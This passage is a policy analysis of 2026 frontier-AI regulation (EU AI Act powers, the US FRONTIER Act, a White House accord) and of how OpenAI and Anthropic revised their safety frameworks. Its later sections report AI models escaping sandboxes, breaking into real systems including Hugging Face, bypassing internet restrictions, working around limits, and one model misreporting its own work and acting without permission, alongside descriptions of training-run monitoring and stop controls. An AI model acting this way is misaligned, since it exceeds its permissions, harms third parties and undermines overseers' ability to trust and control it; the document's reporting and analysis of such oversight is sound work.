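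This is a good legal reply, but it depends on the AI Office having enough expertise and access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining access to it. The Commission can now insist on an evaluation, but it still needs people who can carry one out. In 2025, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff, and warned that it would have to recruit much faster and pay much better to attract leading experts.

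The Commission's power to demand changes is also limited. In the Act's original text, which RGPD's *Article 93* reproduces, it can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but that clause doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after its evaluation of the model raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

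None of these powers expressly covers an order to amend a safety framework. The AI Office could argue that a framework revision is a mitigation measure, since the Code counts the framework among its "governance mitigations", but the Code's definitions don't bind a court interpreting the Act. A negotiated change seems more likely. During talks with the AI Office, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make them legally binding. These commitments could include revising the tests that had failed.

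## Outside assessors and corrective action in the federal FRONTIER Act

The EU's AI Office can question a developer's safety framework but has no express power to order a change. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a licensed outside assessor would recommend specific changes, and the developer would have two weeks to answer. It is much less clear that the developer would have to make the changes.

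Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Instead, Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan published an outline of the revisions on 19 November but no bill text, so the July version is still the only complete one. If the bill hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers convenes,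 the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The assessor applies a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The bill defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as SB 53.

Suppose an assessor expects a new model to bring $20 billion in benefits, and finds a 1 in 100 chance that it will carry out a cyberattack causing $500 billion in damage. The expected loss is $5 billion, a quarter of the benefits, so the model passes under the bill's standard. If a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, it would reduce the expected loss by $4.5 billion. The bill would still let the developer leave the safeguard out, although doing so would be negligent under the Hand formula.

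In this example, the model would fail only if the chance of the attack exceeded 4%. If the developer persuaded the assessor that the benefits were worth $200 billion, the limit would rise to 40%. Such claims would not be hard to make, since Anthropic's revenue alone was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, and customers presumably value a product at more than they pay for it. A model with $20 billion in benefits would pass even if a harm of $1 billion, near the bottom of the catastrophic range, were certain.

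Deaths make the comparison harder because the bill sets no dollar value for a life. US regulators often value a statistical life at around $13 million. At that value, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of $13 billion, so $20 billion in benefits would outweigh it, though few people would call that risk acceptable.

An assessor doesn't have to do the calculation this way. The bill calls for "consideration" of probability and magnitude, not for their product, so an assessor could give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An assessor could also count only the benefits that the model adds to those already available. If a rival's model already provided $19 billion of the $20 billion, the new model would add $1 billion and fail, because the expected loss is $5 billion. The bill doesn't specify which comparison to use, but the regulations it calls for could. A simple improvement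 would be to also require every safeguard that costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

### From an assessment to the developer's answer

The assessor is an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department would license. Only "very large" developers would have to retain one, meaning companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A handful of companies currently meet both thresholds. Developers with $1 billion in such spending and more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a framework and undergo yearly compliance audits like those in Illinois.

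An IVO would judge whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it could therefore fail a framework because its thresholds were too high.

In the earlier example, a developer scheduled its biological test too late in training. On 1 March its IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system. The report identifies the late test as a deficiency and recommends lighter tests at several points during training. By 15 March the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, to implement the recommendation. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a report containing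 its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion.

| Step | Regular assessment | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary | At least every six months | Within 7 days of the IVO's determination |
| Developer describes its actions to the IVO | 14 days after receiving the report | 7 days after receiving the report |
| IVO gives its opinion | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
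| Developer reports to the Under Secretary | 30 days after receiving the IVO's report | 21 days after receiving the IVO's report |
| Developer publishes a summary and redacted report | 30 days after receiving the IVO's report | No such duty |

The developer would also have to review its framework every year, but update it only if "such developer determines appropriate". This is looser than the "as appropriate" in California's SB 53 because it expressly leaves the decision to the developer. But the framework would have to cover "the criteria" that prompt an update, rather than SB 53's "any criteria", so it would be harder for a developer to claim that it has none.

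### New results between assessments

The bill provides for bad test results that arrive between regular assessments. An IVO must submit a supplemental report if "new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes" to a model lead it to conclude that its earlier finding of acceptable mitigation no longer holds, that the corrective actions it recommended would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate.

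The supplemental report must set out any further corrective actions or changes to the framework needed to restore acceptable mitigation. In its answer to the Under Secretary, the developer must identify the actions it has taken or intends to take, "including revisions to the frontier AI framework". No American law now in force connects a new capability so directly to a proposed change in the framework.

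The connection has two weak points. The seven days start when the IVO makes its own determination, and the developer has no express duty to tell the IVO about a worrying result. The developer must give access "upon request", so an IVO would be wise to make a standing request that covers every dangerous-capability test.

The benefit-against-risk standard also makes the trigger harder to meet. In the cyberattack example, suppose the IVO first estimated the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and a later test raised the estimate to 1 in 100. Even with this tenfold increase in risk, the $20 billion in benefits would still outweigh the danger, so the earlier finding would remain valid and the new result would not by itself require a supplemental report.

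The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check a finding, to see whether the developer had made a correction, or because risk had changed significantly after a critical safety incident. A critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model, with no minimum level of harm. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, though it fits SB 53's definition poorly.

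### The 72-hour referral and emergency orders

If an IVO determines that a model falls short of acceptable mitigation in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but doesn't have to.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a model that poses one today arguably poses an imminent one, even if the disaster is far off. A court would probably read the definition more narrowly, because otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing.

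The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too pressing to wait. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

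Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless the order provides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

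An order must describe any corrective action that could end the danger, and the Secretary must lift the order once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. This gives the developer a strong reason to make the correction. But the developer could instead leave the model switched off, and the correction might concern only that model's safeguards, not the testing schedule for the next model.

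### Must the developer adopt the correction?

Short of an emergency order, whether a developer must follow an IVO's recommendations depends on section 5's penalty clause. The clause sets a fine of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. It applies to a very large developer that violates any of seven listed subsections or makes a material misrepresentation or omission in its report after a regular assessment. The relevant subsections require the developer to retain an IVO, give it access, describe its planned actions and send reports on time, but none requires the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations.

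If the developer with the late biological test never answers the IVO, it could owe $30 million after 30 days. If it replies on time that it intends to do nothing, it has probably complied. Arguably, a description of actions taken "to implement the corrective actions" presupposes some action, but that is a weak basis for a fine. The IVO would call the response inadequate, and the Under Secretary would receive that opinion.

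If the developer promises to move the test without intending to, it has made a misrepresentation. The clause contains no clear penalty if the developer makes the promise sincerely but drops the plan in June. The IVO would have to file a supplemental report once it determined that the developer's earlier statement was no longer accurate, and the developer could respond to that report with another plan.

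Some of the wording suggests a duty to adopt the correction. Section 5 refers to "corrective action obligations", and an applicant for an IVO licence must explain its procedure for "prescribing" corrective action. The licensing regulations must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and the Under Secretary might rely on that phrase to make some recommendations compulsory. But the phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and refers to the loss of their licences, and the penalty clause doesn't mention violations of regulations.

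Another provision suggests that the drafters expected some developers to refuse to make the corrections an IVO recommends. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified fall short of the standard, unless the IVO had recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to implement them. The bill does not penalise the developer for that failure.

The list of seven subsections also looks careless. It includes a subsection that developers can't violate, which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, but omits the next one, which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years. A drafter may have used the wrong letter. The lack of a duty to implement corrections is harder to explain as a slip, because no subsection contains one.

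A developer's own framework could create the duty indirectly, because Section 4 requires developers to comply with their frameworks and sets penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If a framework promised to adopt the IVO's corrections within 60 days, a developer that was 60 days late could owe $60 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, frameworks must meet minimum requirements that the Under Secretary sets. If those requirements included such a promise, the IVO's recommendations would become binding in practice, though a developer might challenge the Under Secretary's authority to require it.

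As introduced, the bill obliges a developer to respond to a recommended amendment but not to make it. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill and developed the independent verification model, noticed this and asked for tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan's November outline would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Whether that power would extend to a faulty testing procedure will depend on the legislative text.

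### Can private assessors do the job?

Supporters of IVOs argue that methods for testing AI change too fast for legislation to keep up. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Trahan's office defended an earlier draft in June by arguing that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if technology made them obsolete.

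Developers choose their own assessors, so an IVO that demanded expensive corrections might lose its client to one that estimated the model's benefits more generously. The bill requires applicants to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and leaves the rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary. It is stricter about compliance auditors, banning them from having financial interests in the developer or accepting payment that depends on the result. The bill contains no such ban for IVOs, even though their job is more subjective, so the regulations should include one.

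IVO capacity may be a bigger problem at first. A very large developer would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first such IVO were licensed in January 2028, the duty would begin in January 2029. It would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. With only one or two IVOs, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence, because that would leave some developers without an assessor. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

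Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is becoming harder to understand why they act as they do. Purser had earlier praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases archived.

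The bill would shield licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which plaintiffs would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. People who lost only property could not sue the IVO. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, because one claim could exceed everything they own. But this shield covers even gross carelessness, so the main penalty for a bad assessment is the loss of a licence. That is hard to reconcile with Fathom's hope for verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", especially since catastrophes should be too rare to expose many bad assessments. A cap on damages would have kept some of the incentive to assess carefully. Developers get no comparable immunity, though Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have given them one.

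### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, though a state might argue that duties it enacted earlier are not "new". States could still enforce generally applicable laws, including the unfair competition law under which California is suing OpenAI.

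The ban has no delayed starting date, but developers have a year to publish a federal framework. If the Act were enacted on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, while no federal framework would be due until March 2028. In the meantime, a developer that had promised to amend its framework after a bad test result might have no legal duty to do so.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption of state law and the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had already signed a letter against the June draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its ban on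 state AI laws has no end date.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December that companies need a consistent national standard because conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The small-business argument is weak when applied to the FRONTIER Act's framework and assessment duties, which cover only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

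Trahan's outline would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but deciding which laws qualify might be difficult. Illinois's audit, for example, checks only compliance but applies to some developers too small to need an IVO. Representative Ted Lieu is drafting a separate testing and audit bill that would also allow stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

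### The White House accord

While the bill was in committee, the Trump administration negotiated a voluntary alternative. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The one-page agreement is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

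Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This assessment is closer to an Illinois compliance audit than to an IVO's judgement of adequacy, because a biological test can operate as intended and still be badly designed.

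The accord goes further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because it requires the internal team and the board committee to ensure that any issues are "remediated", while the bill only requires a developer to describe what it will do. But the accord sets no deadline or penalty and doesn't define "issue". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring its auditor might face a deception claim under consumer protection law, but that remedy would be slow and uncertain.

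The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those standards could specify which test results should lead a company to change its procedures, a decision the July bill leaves to the IVO's judgement. Companies would still be free to ignore the standards unless Congress or a state made them binding, which the accord suggests may eventually make sense.

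## How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their frameworks in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their safety rules several times in 2026, mostly without any law requiring those specific changes. Some changes followed test results, while others followed break-ins by the companies' own AI agents, new legal duties or worries about competitors. The most heavily criticised change loosened Anthropic's rules.

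### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than the safeguards the policy required. This commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. By 2025, the policy contained an exception. If a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

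In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of the old conditions for going ahead are now only recommendations. Anthropic also added a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

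Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve the strongest security measures alone. The argument about tests is awkward because an unclear result had led Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and nine months later it cited the same kind of uncertainty as one reason for removing a firm rule.

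### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said the new document was meant to explain how the company's practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as the "Frontier AI Framework" that SB 53 requires, and the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that may go beyond the law.

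The two overlap, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is firmer on some points.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No release of a model rated High until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | No release while residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" |
| Development | A Critical model needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans" | OpenAI "may" approve continued development if residual risk is acceptable |
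| Models covered | Those that reach its capability thresholds, with no computing threshold | Models released externally, and "in some cases" those used internally |
| Manipulation of the public | Left to other policies | Included, though the approach is "exploratory" |

The last row shows the law widening a company's rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reports that the company moved persuasion risks out of that framework in April 2025. The new document brings back harmful manipulation because the EU Code lists it among the risks that every signatory must assess.

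In other respects the May document may have reduced what California can enforce. Its top cyber tier matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical level almost word for word, but carries no separate duty to protect the model during development. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on specific misalignment safeguards in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" in the May document, which would make a similar complaint harder to prove. California's attorney general could argue that both frameworks bind the company, because OpenAI says they "together describe OpenAI's practices". No court has considered that argument.

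### The August changes

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on 7 August because it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, so OpenAI was still applying its existing rules. Axios' later *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

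Eleven days later, OpenAI changed them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the preliminary evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks well. It had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools.

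The new rule requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI also began requiring stronger isolation for programs that models write.

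These changes dealt with a fault in the procedure itself. OpenAI had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, so it had not been monitoring it, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, cited in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Constantin also reports that OpenAI thinks its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. Press reports said OpenAI would rewrite the framework, while OpenAI promised in its post to "evolve" it to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The company appears not to have published a replacement by early December, so the old text still stands and the new rules are scattered across blog posts.

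### A failed assumption in September

On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training got limited access to the internet, which its environment was supposed to prevent. OpenAI had written a safety case for this work, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to carry out. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

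The monitoring system raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and someone did so manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff missed the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had announced a month earlier.

OpenAI abandoned that training run. It then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October, while it checked that it had closed the gap and tested the system further. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) notes that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

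In the week after the pause became public, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of a test result. The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. There is no sign that this result led OpenAI to change a rule.

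### Safety cases and staged review

At the end of September, OpenAI still called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Six weeks later, it was requiring every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

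On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out the new rules in one document. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI says this is because the Hugging Face incident showed the danger of relying on sandboxes alone, and because it cannot yet count on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training.

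The November rules require a review before OpenAI's staff can use a model for practical work, whatever the model's capability rating. This is stricter than the Preparedness Framework's procedure, but the rules state only that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards under that framework, "may" review the decisions.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order, so the system would have helped only a little. Clear rules about who must stop a run, and on what evidence, would have helped more.

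### Anthropic's incidents and its October suspension

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Each happened in a cybersecurity test that was meant to be a simulation but was mistakenly connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

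On 9 October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, this time during both evaluations and ordinary internal use. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The suspension makes testing safer but may make it less informative. A model can't search the web during an offline test, so the result may understate what an attacker with an internet connection could achieve. Anthropic would have to allow for this when it judges whether a result rules out a dangerous capability. The suspension is also easier to reverse than a written rule, since Anthropic could presumably lift it without amending its Responsible Scaling Policy.

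### Causes and directions

| Date (2026) | Change | Main cause | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause | Competition | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| 28 May | OpenAI publishes a framework for legal compliance | Law | Wider in subject, vaguer on safeguards |
| 18 August | OpenAI extends monitoring and isolation | Incident and test result | Stricter |
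| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses its most capable models | Incident | Stricter, temporarily |
| 9 October | Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | Incidents | Stricter, for as long as it lasts |
| 18 November | OpenAI sets out safety cases, staged review and offline training | Incidents | Stricter |

The causes of these changes are hard to classify. OpenAI told reporters in August that it was tightening its standards generally as its models improved, not only because of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, but they weren't test results in the usual sense, because no score crossed a threshold. They showed that the tests themselves were unsafe. A trigger that mentions only capability thresholds would not have covered them.

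### Amendments that loosen the rules

A duty to amend requires a developer to change its framework, but not necessarily to make it stricter. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 2.8 for uplift in a biological test and promises to "revise the biological threshold within 60 days" of any result above it. If a new model scores 3.1, the developer can keep that promise by raising the limit to 3.5, explaining that experts now consider the old figure too cautious, and then release the model.

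Something similar can happen without a formal duty. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It then activated ASL-3 for the new model. The narrower standard may have been right, since defending against a determined employee is very difficult, but the change made the requirement easier to meet just as it took effect.

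Companies sometimes specify in advance when they may loosen their safety requirements. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's new framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Because this condition depends entirely on the rival's model, OpenAI could use it even if its own tests had just shown that more protection was needed.

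SB 53 does not require a developer to give public notice or get an outside reviewer's agreement before loosening its framework. Requiring one or the other would be better than forbidding all loosening, which would preserve mistakes. A developer should be free to retire a test that has become too easy for its models, such as Anthropic's old virology questions.

Some of the justifications that the companies did publish are easier to check than others. In September, OpenAI identified the assumption that had failed and the control it was repairing, so outsiders could judge whether the repair addressed the failure. Anthropic's argument in February rests on a prediction about how rivals would behave if it paused, which no test of Claude could confirm or refute. Anthropic did not say it made the change because of evidence that its models had become safer.

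### Could an outsider tell when a revision is due?

Under Section 7 of its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months, and also on the basis of "factors considered by OpenAI's legal function", such as changes in model capabilities, incidents affecting the industry and new safeguards. The legal department oversees updates and decides which ones are required. Two boards or board committees see material updates, and OpenAI publishes the changes with reasons within 30 days.

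An outsider can check the last step. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an edit to the framework's web page on 10 September, and its *Change record* (2026) shows that the edit affected only formatting. The framework itself is a separate document. The more important decision, whether an update is necessary, comes earlier. Astra's cyber results and the Hugging Face attack both appear to be among the factors that the clause lists, but if OpenAI's lawyers considered them and concluded that no update was necessary, the clause would not require them to tell anyone.

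Another sentence in section 7 is easier to test. OpenAI "commits to ensuring" that the framework is state-of-the-art and kept up to date with its policies and procedures under SB 53 and the EU Code. The published framework describes restricted network access for models, but it doesn't mention safety cases or a review before each stage, both of which OpenAI announced in November. Anyone can compare the two documents and ask whether the framework is out of date. OpenAI might reply that its research rules go beyond what those laws cover, but this would be a weaker reply for rules about catastrophic risk from internal use, which SB 53 does cover.

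The clause on model reports is firmer because it repeats the EU Code's trigger for updating them. But it applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act, and the company would hold most of the evidence that the trigger had been met.

Incidents are also hard for outsiders to see. In September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing misaligned behaviour after Reuters reported that the company had known of an earlier episode on a German wiki site and chosen not to disclose it (CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*). Employees can report a possible case, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with outside organisations (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). California argues in its lawsuit that OpenAI's lack of transparency leaves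 the true extent of the problem unknown (Associated Press).

Outside assessors could narrow this gap. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four is assigned to decide whether the framework needs revision, but any findings they publish might make it difficult for OpenAI to claim that nothing relevant had changed.

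Anthropic's policy has mainly described how changes are made, without listing events that require them. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic also promised to update the public text before a change took effect. This was better than California's 30-day rule, because outsiders could see a looser rule before the company relied on it. They still could not tell whether a test result should have led to an amendment.

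The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy contained one clear trigger. Anthropic committed to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so an outsider could in principle have compared the two dates to check whether it had done so. Later versions left that commitment out. Since February, the risk reports have been the most useful substitute. Anthropic publishes them on a schedule, and readers can see when it becomes less confident about a risk, but it does not appear to have said how much doubt would require it to revise the policy itself.

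### The Center for AI Safety statement

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, in The Next Web, lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

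The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Their statement is a judgement of the company's conduct and doesn't show that any particular Claude model poses an unacceptable risk. But the criticism of the February decision is serious. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company most, which is when rivals are close behind. If competition is a good enough reason to withdraw the promise, the promise was never going to hold in the situation Anthropic made it for.

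Anthropic would reply that pausing alone might only hand the lead to a less careful developer. Its preference for a joint slowdown is at least consistent with that argument. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan to slow AI development, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported, CNA reports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continued rapid progress, and President Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence.

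OpenAI also wants shared rules. It argued in a company post that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by ai-today.org. The proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed limits, but it doesn't yet set the first limit.

OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence that a company can stop without waiting for the others. It slowed its work twice in two months and cancelled a release. But the pauses lasted only about two weeks and 11 days, so they are little evidence of whether a company could sustain a year-long stop. Cancelling the release also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Mowshowitz observed that it left Anthropic in a strong position, and suggested that Anthropic hold back its own next large models until the end of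 the year unless a rival caught up.

Both companies also defend flexibility by saying that they are still learning. OpenAI expects its training guidelines to "evolve", and the September incident supports that view, since it exposed a fault that the August rules had not prevented. This is a good reason not to fix the content of every safeguard in advance, but a much weaker reason to leave the trigger for changes vague. OpenAI could promise that whenever an assumption in one of its safety cases fails, it will publish within 30 days which rule it has changed, or why it has changed none. It could still choose the remedy, and outsiders would know when to expect an answer.
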